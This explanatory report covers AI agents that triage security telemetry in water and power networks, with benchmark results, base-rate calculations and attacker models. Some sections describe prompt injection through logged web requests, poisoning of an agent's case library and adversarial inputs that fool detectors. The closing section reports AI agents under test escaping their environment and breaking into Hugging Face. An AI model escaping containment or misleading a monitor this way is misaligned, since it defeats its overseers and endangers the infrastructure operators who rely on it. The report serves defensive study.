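# Security risks of AI agents that monitor code execution in critical infrastructure networks

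## What a monitoring agent is and where it sits in an infrastructure network

A monitoring agent is an AI system that reads telemetry from a network (the logs, measurements and traces that machines record about their own activity), judges whether the activity is malicious, and reports or acts on that judgement. Operators of power, water and transport systems are beginning to use such agents on networks that contain operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes, as opposed to office information technology (IT). In a large organisation, the agent supports a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch the organisation's systems for attacks, though a small operator may not have one.

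Industrial operators are short of time and staff. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by SANS Institute, a security training and research company. In the previous year, 34% had a cyber incident in their industrial systems, and defenders caught only 41% of those incidents within 24 hours. At 68% of the organisations, losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk. These shortages make software that can read every log entry at any hour attractive. But outsiders supply some of the text in those entries, and a language model can mistake that text for an instruction or a trustworthy explanation.

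### A small water utility, level by level

A hypothetical water utility supplies a town of 20,000 people. Pumps lift water from two wells through a treatment works to a tank on a hill. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeat a short control program many times a second, start and stop the pumps and set the chlorine dose. In the control room, one server collects readings and shows them on the operators' screens, another stores their history, and an engineer's workstation has the software that programs the PLCs. The office network hosts e-mail, billing and a public website where customers report leaks. A contractor connects remotely to maintain the controllers, and at night one person is on call from home. The sector has little security capacity to spare. CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2* says that an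 assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency lists water services among the sectors that face greater challenges than banking, electricity or telecommunications.

Engineers describe such a layout by its Purdue levels, which run from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the same levels to sort the uses of AI in industrial networks. In this scheme, predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast or classify new ones, are typically at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the OT network. The table applies this scheme to the water utility.

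| Purdue level | At the water utility | What telemetry can show about execution | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps, valves, tank and chlorine sensors | Only physical effects: flow, pressure, dose | Data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs | New control logic, changes of operating mode, changed setpoints | Small pre-trained models on some newer controllers, for example for local anomaly detection |
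| 2 | Operators' screens and the server behind them | Process starts, logins, commands to controllers | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | History server, engineering workstation | Process starts, scripts, system calls, transfers of control programs | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office computers, billing, e-mail, website | Process starts, scripts, web requests, account activity | Language models and agents for business processes; threat detection across IT and OT data |

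The agencies present these as "established and potential" applications, so the scheme shows where each technique fits rather than how widely it is deployed. It also explains why a language-model agent in the office network gets information about the pumps only from copies of readings that lower levels send up. The agent can still act on those lower levels, because the agencies' examples for levels 4 and 5 include autonomous defence of both OT and IT systems.

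### What the records contain

Monitoring code execution can involve several kinds of evidence. When a program starts, the operating system can log its name, its command line, the account that launched it and the program that called it. A word processor that launches a command shell on a billing clerk's computer stands out in such a log. Script logging keeps the text of the commands themselves, which helps when an attacker uses only tools already on the machine. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection. Recording them gives the most detail but produces an enormous amount of data.

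The water utility's web server logs each request, including the page requested, the address it came from, and the descriptive fields that the visitor's software filled in. Controllers are harder to monitor because many keep little or no log that a security team could use. Evidence that someone has changed a PLC's logic usually comes from traffic that carries a new program to the controller, activity on the engineering workstation, or a comparison between the running program and a stored copy.

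Much of this evidence is never recorded. The 2025 SANS industrial survey found that 12.6% of organisations could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems, with the largest gaps near controllers and process equipment, according to SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow Recovery Across Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* gives the 2026 figure as 13%. Estimates of how many operators monitor OT vary widely, but the two here both describe a minority. Control Design's *Honeywell strengthens OT Cybersecurity Suite* cites a World Economic Forum figure of 32% of organisations with industrial environments. Dragos, a security firm that sells network monitoring, puts it at fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.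 The two figures are not directly comparable because the Forum counts organisations and Dragos counts networks.

An intrusion at a US utility in May 2025 illustrates how missing telemetry limits an investigation. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), which draws on Dragos's annual review, the attackers exploited two flaws in a mobile device management product, copied user details and login tokens, and reused them to move between machines. The neighbouring networks had recorded too little telemetry for responders to establish whether the attackers had moved toward the OT systems, and no monitoring agent could have established this afterwards from the data available.

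### Rules, trained detectors and language-model agents

Three kinds of software read this telemetry, and a monitoring setup often combines them. The first, a detector, is a rule or trained model that scores activity and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A person writes the condition for a rule, which might, for example, raise an alert if any machine other than the engineering workstation sends a program to a PLC. Such a rule is predictable and easy to check, but it misses whatever its author did not foresee. A trained model learns its condition from examples. It might learn how the pumps, the tank level and the network traffic normally vary together, then score each new hour of data by how far it departs from that pattern.

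Two numbers describe a detector's quality. The detection rate is the share of malicious events it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alerts. If the water utility's machines produce 100,000 harmless events a day, a rate of 1% means 1,000 false alerts a day for a staff of perhaps three. The staff have to triage the alerts, which means deciding which are real attacks and how urgent they are.

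Triage is the task that operators most readily give to a language-model agent. A large language model is trained on text and produces text in response to a prompt. An agent wraps such a model in software that lets it call tools, see the results and choose its next step. The agent can read an alert alongside a maintenance ticket and the text of a script, then give a verdict on whether the event is, for example, benign, suspicious or malicious. Rules and most trained detectors cannot use a sentence in a ticket that way, but the agent is less predictable. CISA points out that developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different responses.

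Official and commercial sources use the word "agent" more loosely. The agencies' definition also covers systems that combine several machine-learning techniques with autonomous action but contain no language model, so the deployment figures below may include such systems.

### The agent's cycle

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes how language-model agents handle incidents in IT operations by finding and fixing faults. The same sequence fits security monitoring. It typically begins when a rule or anomaly detector raises an alert, which activates the agent. A ticket or a chat message from an employee can also activate it, or an operator can schedule it to review the night's logs every morning.

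Suppose that at 02:40 a rule at the water utility fires because the engineering workstation has sent a new program to the PLC at the treatment works. The agent receives the alert as its initial input and queries the stored telemetry over several rounds, using each result to choose the next query. It looks up which account was logged in, finds that it was the contractor's, and checks where the remote connection came from. It then looks up which processes ran on the workstation in the preceding hour, checks whether the chlorine dose has changed since, and searches the ticket system for planned maintenance. Pasquini and colleagues note that agents commonly have purpose-built functions for such queries and sometimes a general command shell, which can change a system as easily as inspect it.

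The agent then diagnoses the cause of the alert. If a ticket describes an overnight update and the connection came from the contractor's usual address, the agent will probably judge the activity benign. If neither is true, it may conclude that someone has stolen the contractor's password. Finally, it submits the finding, either to a person or to another agent that carries out the remedy. Some designs also let the agent consult a memory of earlier cases or a library of documents, so its conclusion about tonight's alert can influence how it handles next month's.

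### Three degrees of authority

The operator decides how much the agent may do after the diagnosis. An agent that *advises* writes a report, and a person decides on and carries out any response. One that *acts after approval* prepares a specific step, such as disabling the contractor's account, and executes it once the on-call engineer agrees. One that *acts alone* disables the account and tells the engineer afterwards. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish only between human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous operation. CISA separates passive AI from active AI. Passive AI makes recommendations that an operator can feed into the normal process for approving changes. Active AI directly influences control, and problems can escalate before anyone notices, so CISA advises limiting its use.

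An agent can have different degrees of authority for different tasks. The water utility might require approval before the agent acts on any account, but let it close alerts it classifies as harmless. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but the agent is still acting alone because the engineer never sees the alerts it dismisses.

An agent's actual access can also differ from the access it is officially given. A separate 2026 SANS survey on AI threats to industrial systems asked about AI that organisations use for automation, production optimisation or process control. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 26% of those deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether this was possible. The survey attributes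 the uncertainty to divided responsibility, because an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor each supply a part and none of them documents what the combination can do. These systems are not monitoring agents, but an operator who connects a monitoring agent through the same suppliers can also end up not knowing whether it can write to control systems.

### How far operators have deployed them

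No public, official count of monitoring agents in infrastructure networks exists yet, but officials in two states have sought information about utilities' use of AI in general. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar review in October. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that his office knows the state's utilities have used AI, but that the extent and scope are not public.

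The remaining evidence comes from surveys, many of them paid for by vendors. The most relevant is a July 2026 Takepoint Research study sponsored by two sellers of OT security products and a trade publication. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI for OT security in production and 16.2% had it in a pilot or proof of concept. Use of AI of any kind was more common, at 33.8% for threat detection and alerting, 24.5% for supporting SOC staff and 22.2% for incident response and triage. The announcement also gives a figure of 87.7%, which combines respondents who use AI with those who are evaluating or planning it. Because the sponsors stood to gain from a picture of wide adoption, the 5.0% figure is more credible than the 87.7%.

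Honeywell, which sells industrial control and security products, reports a much higher figure than Takepoint's 5%. According to Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years*, 72% of respondents in Honeywell's 2026 benchmark use AI for threat detection, and 23% report "autonomous or agentic operation" for that task. The wording may explain much of the gap, since a trained detector that runs unattended could count as autonomous, and different samples may explain the rest.

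SANS has a less direct stake in the answer, although its surveys have sponsors too. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announces the survey on AI threats, acknowledges a sponsor and lists a marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT as co-presenter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in SANS's main industrial survey, a third of organisations were deploying AI or automation tools to cover possible staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies in real time. That third includes automation without AI, so it is a rough upper limit on the share using AI this way.

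Larger numbers in circulation mostly describe other things:

- Cisco's finding that 61% of industrial organisations actively deploy AI at scale, in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026), covers everything from process automation to quality inspection.
- Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 US investor-owned utilities in April 2026 and found 38% piloting or deploying agentic AI, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. The subject was resilience to storms and wildfire, and the most mature uses of AI were asset inspection, condition monitoring, fault detection and outage management.
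- The SANS survey on AI threats found 37% deploying or piloting AI in OT, again for automation and process control.

Security teams across all sectors are further along, but fewer have mature deployments than headline adoption figures suggest. SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026) reports that only 27% of practitioners call their deployment mature production, and that 63% report significant shortcomings of AI in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. Among SOCs, 79% use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*. As of 2026, trained detectors appear to be established among industrial operators that monitor their networks at all, while agents that investigate and respond appear to be mostly in trials, so the water utility would be an early adopter.

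### Where an attacker can stand

How an attacker might mislead the agent depends on what the attacker can reach. An *outsider* can only send traffic, which at the water utility means loading pages on the website, filling in the leak form or sending e-mail. Servers log part of what they receive, so this is enough to put text in front of the agent. Telemetry injection means getting attacker-chosen text into a target's telemetry by sending requests that the target records. Pasquini and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has no account on the system and doesn't know which model the agent uses. Their attack needs a public interface and at least one record that includes information from it. Industrial networks have many devices that outsiders can probe. Help Net Security reports that 44% in the SANS survey on AI threats named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in, up from 33%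 in 2025.

An *intruder* already controls one machine, perhaps the billing clerk's computer after a phishing e-mail. The intruder can run programs there and, with enough privileges, forge or delete the machine's records of those programs. Pasquini and colleagues point out that earlier research on deceiving automated network defences assumed this stronger position.

A *supplier*, such as the contractor who maintains the PLCs or the company that provides the agent or its model, has legitimate access. An attacker who compromises a supplier can use updates, laptops and credentials that the utility trusts. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of respondents naming supply-chain compromise as an entry point rose from 21% to 30%. The share naming removable media, which includes engineering laptops and the drives vendors use to deliver patches, rose from 15% to 24%.

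An attacker in these positions can try three techniques against the agent itself. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in data that a language model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction or as trusted context. For example, an outsider could submit a leak report that contains a false explanation for a suspicious login. Data poisoning corrupts the data that a model or agent learns from, or that it stores and later consults. A supplier could tamper with the recordings of "normal" pump behaviour used to train a detector, or an intruder could plant false entries in the agent's case library. An adversarial input is altered so that a trained model misjudges it while it still does what the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could add harmless-looking features to malware until a detector's score falls below the alert threshold.

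Researchers usually measure these techniques by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. That goal varies between studies, so attacks with the same success rate can pose very different dangers. One experiment counts changing a verdict from malicious to benign as success, while another requires the agent to run a damaging command.

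## How the agent turns execution records into a verdict

An exploit uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its developers did not intend, such as run an attacker's commands. An intrusion that starts this way leaves traces on several machines, and no single log contains all of them. Detectors usually flag one or two traces, so the agent has to find the others, decide which are related, and judge whether they have an innocent explanation.

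### One exploit, from web request to verdict

Suppose the water utility's website lets customers attach a photograph to a leak report, and the code that receives the photographs has a flaw. At 01:12 an outsider sends a request that exploits it. The web server logs an upload and an error, much like the failed requests that automated scanners cause every night. The operating system also records that the web server program has started a command shell, which is less ordinary. Over the next forty minutes the intruder saves a program on the server, copies login details from its memory and uses a stolen password to log in to the history server, which is reachable because of a forgotten firewall rule. The intruder then installs a background service there that starts whenever the machine restarts.

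If both servers run Windows with the right logging switched on, each step leaves a record. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system that runs simple detectors, then a language-model agent. It matches steps like these to numbered events in Windows's own logs and in Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs process activity in more detail.

| Time | Machine | What the intruder does | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
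| 01:12 | Web server | Makes the website's software start a shell | Process start (Sysmon 1) |
| 01:15 | Web server | Saves a program | File creation (Sysmon 11) |
| 01:31 | Web server | Copies login details | One process reads the memory of the login service (Sysmon 10) |
| 01:48 | History server | Logs in with a stolen password | Successful login (Windows Security 4624) |
| 01:52 | History server | Installs a service | New service (Windows 7045) |

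A rule that detects web servers starting shells fires at 01:12. A detector trained on which machines normally log in to the history server gives the 01:48 login a high score because the web server has never logged in there before. The utility has no alert for new files or new services, since its contractor creates both during ordinary maintenance.

The agent works outwards from the first alert, as human analysts do. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts note the entities in an alert (accounts, machines, addresses, files), search for other alerts and events that mention them, and repeat the process with any new entities they find. At the utility, the agent searches the following hour's records for the web server named in the alert and finds the saved program and the memory access. Because the memory access may have exposed passwords, the agent looks up which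 accounts had logged in to that server and searches for them elsewhere. One appears in the history server's log at 01:48, so the agent searches that machine and finds the new service.

Each link depends on a value that two records share, such as an account name, an address or a time. The agent can miss a link if the history server's clock runs an hour slow, or if its log identifies machines only by an internal number. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave their test agents tools to fetch alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an account or address, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine an identifier belonged to.

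The contractor could have installed the service, and the login used a valid password. But the contractor would not have connected through a shell that the website's software started, so no innocent explanation covers the whole sequence. The agent classifies the activity as malicious and names both servers and the stolen account. It still has not determined whether the intruder went on to the engineering workstation or the PLCs.

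### Why most alerts are false

A rule that catches a malicious shell will also fire on harmless events, which vastly outnumber malicious ones. Axelsson (1999) therefore argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produced 1,000,000 records a day, of which 20 came from two intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%.

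His calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of events that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Consider a regional electricity company whose machines produce 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It flags 9.9 malicious events a day on average, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Now add a monitoring agent that triages the alerts, keeping a share *k* of the true ones and a share *g* of the false ones:

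share of kept alerts that are real = *pdk* / (*pdk* + (1 − *p*)*fg*)

With *k* at 95% and *g* at 2%, the daily totals are as follows.

| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the detector | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After the agent | 9.4 | about 200 | about 1 in 22 |

A team could not read 10,000 alerts a day but might manage 200. Axelsson expected a human officer to learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, a fatigue that does not affect software. However, the agent wrongly closes a true alert about every two days. An intrusion usually produces several events, so one wrong closure does not necessarily hide all of it.

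The second formula is exact if the company measures *k* and *g* on alerts from its own detector. If it takes them from a published test, it assumes conditional independence, meaning that among harmless events, and likewise among malicious ones, the agent is equally likely to keep an event whether or not the detector flagged it. This is often too optimistic, because an alarming name on a harmless maintenance script may both trip the rule and mislead the agent. If the agent kept 10% of this detector's false alerts rather than 2%, analysts would face 1,000 of them a day.

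Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the agent when so few alerts are real threats. An agent that closed all of the company's alerts without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time.

### How well agents investigate when nobody interferes

Models generally do worse in published tests that require them to find more of the evidence themselves. These tests also differ in the models and scoring methods they use, which could explain some or all of the pattern.

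*CyberSOCEval* (2025) gives models all the evidence. One set of its questions presents output from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs suspect software and records its processes and network traffic, along with a list of answers to choose from. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a model scores on the strict measure only when it picks every correct option and no others, and that the longest prompts reach 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes multiple-choice questions for not requiring a model to extract evidence from raw telemetry.

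*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) goes further by requiring a verdict. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to classify 135 network alerts from two public datasets as true or false. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alerts and was still highly accurate on the real ones. But Tsegai and colleagues point out that each alert comes with a selected recording of network traffic, so the model does not have to decide where to look.

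Wu and colleagues simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems and collected the logs in 57 database tables. The agent starts with one alert and a question, such as which account a later step used, and has up to 25 turns to query the database. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that contains an intermediate finding earns part of a point. Over 589 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, compared with 0.293 for the older GPT-4o. Models that wrote more valid queries scored higher (a correlation of 0.86), so much of the difficulty was in learning how the database was organised.

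When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables and left only raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 in a setting with fewer turns. An agent therefore gets useful direction from detectors' alerts, and may do worse against a new technique that no detector recognises. Every question in the test presupposes an attack, though, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can conclude that nothing happened, which matters for triage.

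Tsegai and colleagues ran a test closer to a SOC's daily work. They replayed four days of logs from a company network under a staged attack and gave GPT-4.1 one alert at a time. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The model had to retrieve any further evidence itself and then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. They tested five common agent designs. One made a few searches and answered, another used each result to choose the next search, a third ran three investigations and took a vote, and two reviewed their own conclusions. The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

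The same researchers then built AIDA, which splits the work between roles. One gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. Another challenges that conclusion without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge either decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. With the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and its published scores imply that it escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or 1.2%. A good design can therefore achieve the rates assumed for the electricity company on a favourable test.

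If AIDA's rates held for the company's alerts, it would pass on about 9.6 true and 117 false alerts a day. The simplest design escalated only one harmless alert in the test, which works out to about 10 false alerts a day, but it would pass on only 5.9 true ones. For 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $1,100 (about $0.11 an alert) and the simplest design roughly $160 (about $0.016 an alert).

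AIDA's result needs some caution because its developers tuned its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from outsiders scanning the website for pages and weak points. Only two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them. In a second recording, which included remote command execution and data theft, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts.

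The detection rate also depends on the model. On a 300-alert subset, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B caught 92.6% of attack alerts under AIDA, the same as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught 9.3%. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models of 2026.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of execution records in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. They gave five models Linux and Windows logs of what each process read, wrote, launched and connected to. On recordings from a large US defence research exercise, all five models flagged all five attacks in the triage task. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also flagged harmless activity in 8% of log chunks, Llama 4 Maverick in 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in about 80%. The scoring credits a detection if a model flags any part of an attack recording, so the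 Gemini models' perfect detection is little evidence that they can tell attacks from harmless activity.

GPT-5 raised 12 false alarms on the ten harmless recordings, nearly two a minute, since the recordings last less than seven minutes in total. A language model that read everything would raise more false alarms than analysts could handle, so it makes sense to let cheaper detectors choose what it reads. The models were much worse at finding lateral movement, an intruder's move from one machine to another, such as the 01:48 login at the water utility. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 instances, and GPT-5 found one. All five models in the study date from 2025.

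Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, asked agents to hunt through raw Windows logs without an initial alert. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agents were given a briefing on the threat, 75,000 to 135,000 records and 50 queries, and had to submit the exact time of each malicious event. Chona and colleagues report that the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that none of the 11 models in a later run passed. The scoring is severe, because an analyst who finds a few of an intruder's events may already have caught the intruder. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells security agents, so it benefits from results that show general-purpose models failing without such a product.

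*SecRespond* (2026), in which agents worked on machines after a break-in, also supports the general pattern. The agents could find the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to search the disk on their own initiative or finish the repair.

The telemetry in these tests comes from office computers, servers, cloud services and ordinary networks, so the results are relevant to the utility's web server and history server. They provide no evidence on whether an agent can tell a malicious change to the chlorine dose from a routine one, or recognise an unauthorised program being sent to a PLC.

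There is even less field evidence, and most of it concerns chat assistants. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, summarises a study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common themes were what a command meant (31%) and help with writing and editing (22%). *REFINE* (2026) likewise reports that analysts mainly use language models to understand material rather than to make triage decisions. Neither finding measures how often an agent's verdicts are right in a working SOC.

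### Errors that need no attacker

The errors in these tests arose without anyone trying to deceive the model. One of the most serious for an industrial operator is when the agent dismisses a real attack after its searches find nothing. Tsegai and colleagues compared attack alerts for which an agent had retrieved some records with those for which every search came back empty. The design that chooses each search from the previous result dismissed 30.3% of the alerts with records and 98.6% of those without. Across all five designs, the agent had retrieved no records for 211 of the 602 missed attacks. Some of those attacks may have been harder to investigate anyway, but none of the designs checked whether the agent had searched widely enough before it treated an empty result as reassurance.

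Gaps in telemetry make this error more likely. If the water utility's PLCs keep no log of program changes, a search for such changes returns nothing whether or not someone has altered the chlorine program. AIDA records empty results as unresolved gaps, separately from failed searches. But a search for data that nobody collects completes normally and looks like any other empty result. To tell the difference, the agent would also need a list of what each machine records.

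The volume of logs causes other mistakes. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and logs quickly exceed it. In one three-minute scenario, Anand and colleagues' Windows logging tool produced 1,782,760 lines. They cut logs into chunks that fitted a window of 128,000 tokens and had the model judge each chunk separately, so it could judge a login without seeing the file theft in another chunk that explained it. They also condensed the logs into lines that state which process did what to which object, reducing the three-minute log to 3,189 lines. Llama 4 Maverick did better with condensed logs on every task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well or better with the originals. Larger chunks made little consistent difference for the Gemini models.

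A model can also infer a motive that is not in the records. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on names. One harmless scheduled task had a name that suggested clearing logs and ran a file whose name suggested deleting a security archive. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both took the names as signs of an attacker covering their tracks. A simple detector could make the same mistake, so in practice the assumption that its errors are independent of the model's can fail.

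These explanations can sound as convincing as correct ones. When the models had found a real attack, another model scored their explanations for accuracy, and the averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5 depending on the task. But the study did not score explanations for false alarms, which are the ones an analyst would need help rejecting. In one of Tsegai and colleagues' cases, the role that gathers evidence reported 95% confidence that seven logins in three minutes were an attack. The challenger noted that the log contained no failed login or outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

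Asking a model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall in both designs that did so. The review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 right ones wrong in the first design, and corrected 25 and made 132 wrong in the second. In most of the first design's reversals, the model had no new evidence and reinterpreted what it had already read. AIDA's separate judge changed 31 verdicts, all correctly, but all 31 were false alarms rather than missed attacks.

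Verdicts also vary with details that should not matter. Anand and colleagues ran the same scenarios with original and condensed logs and counted 75 false alarms, only one of which appeared in both formats. A revised prompt more than doubled Llama 4 Maverick's combined score on triage but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs with the same model and available records. The designs agreed on only 58 of the 225 attack alerts, with all five catching 32 and all five missing 26.

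Because the agents disagree, an operator could combine several of them, but harmless alerts are so common that this could produce many false alarms. If an operator had escalated every alert that at least one of the five designs flagged as malicious, it would have caught 88% of the attack alerts but also escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At that rate, analysts at the electricity company would receive about 1,400 false alerts a day. Escalating only the alerts that all five designs flagged would have eliminated the false alarms but caught only 14% of the attack alerts.

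Some verdicts depend on facts that are not in the telemetry. Four of the 19 shared false alarms involved activity that security teams might reasonably judge differently, such as switching off a system integrity check. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to account roles, approved maintenance and change records, which could settle many such cases. The water utility would then have to enter the contractor's visits in the ticket system before the agent reads the night's logs.

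## Which exploits become easier to detect and which harder

A monitoring agent helps most against exploits that leave several traces, none alarming enough for a busy analyst to pursue, and least against those that leave no record or look like ordinary maintenance.

### Linking weak signals

Consider one machine at the water utility, watched for one hour. Assume that an intruder is active in 1 of every 100,000 such machine-hours. Assume too that each of four traces (say a new file, a new service, an odd login and a large transfer) is 20 times as common in those hours as in harmless ones. If the traces are independent of one another, Bayes' theorem gives:

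odds of an intrusion after *n* traces = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Each *r* is how many times more common a trace is during an intrusion than otherwise. One trace raises the odds of an intrusion to about 1 to 5,000, too low to justify alerting anyone. All four together raise the odds to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. Simple rules test each trace separately, whereas an agent can gather all four.

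In practice, one visit by the contractor can produce a new file, a new service and an odd login together, so the traces are not independent and the true probability is lower than the formula gives. If a careful intruder keeps each trace only 1.5 times as common during an intrusion as at other times, all four together raise the odds just fivefold, to about 1 to 20,000.

### How defenders noticed three intrusions run by AI agents

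In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they escaped the test environment to look for material that would help them solve the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

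Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with discovering the compromise. The company uses a language model, which it does not name, to triage security telemetry, and correlating several weak signals flagged the intrusion. Each of the intruders' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation, according to a SANS author who co-wrote the post-mortem he describes.

Other accounts are less flattering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's fuller account, reports that several security tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the company's AI tools did correlate the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The second version fits Hugging Face's remedy better, since the company changed its alerting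 so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The day mattered because the intruders were busiest on Saturday, 11 July, when they took 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions. By noze's account, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers at 22:43 UTC that day. They had that access for nearly 40 hours, until their last action at 14:14 on Monday, which came after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face does not say when its software first linked the signals, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from the alerting failure.

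The intruders were not especially stealthy. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their actions failed. Failed actions also leave records, which give a monitoring agent more events to link but make the few successful actions harder to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that responders had to correlate thousands of weak signals while the intruders kept trying new paths.

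OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which software tries many network entry points in turn. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that an internal software server had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A third alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual requests to an identity system. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face compromise 23 days after its first alert and nine days after the compromise began.

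The security firm Sysdig recorded a faster intrusion on 10 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how the attacker broke into an internet-facing programming notebook, stole cloud credentials, used them to obtain a login key and copied an internal database. This took 69 minutes according to the published timeline, but under an hour according to the accompanying text. The last stage took less than two minutes. Clark does not say what raised the alarm or when.

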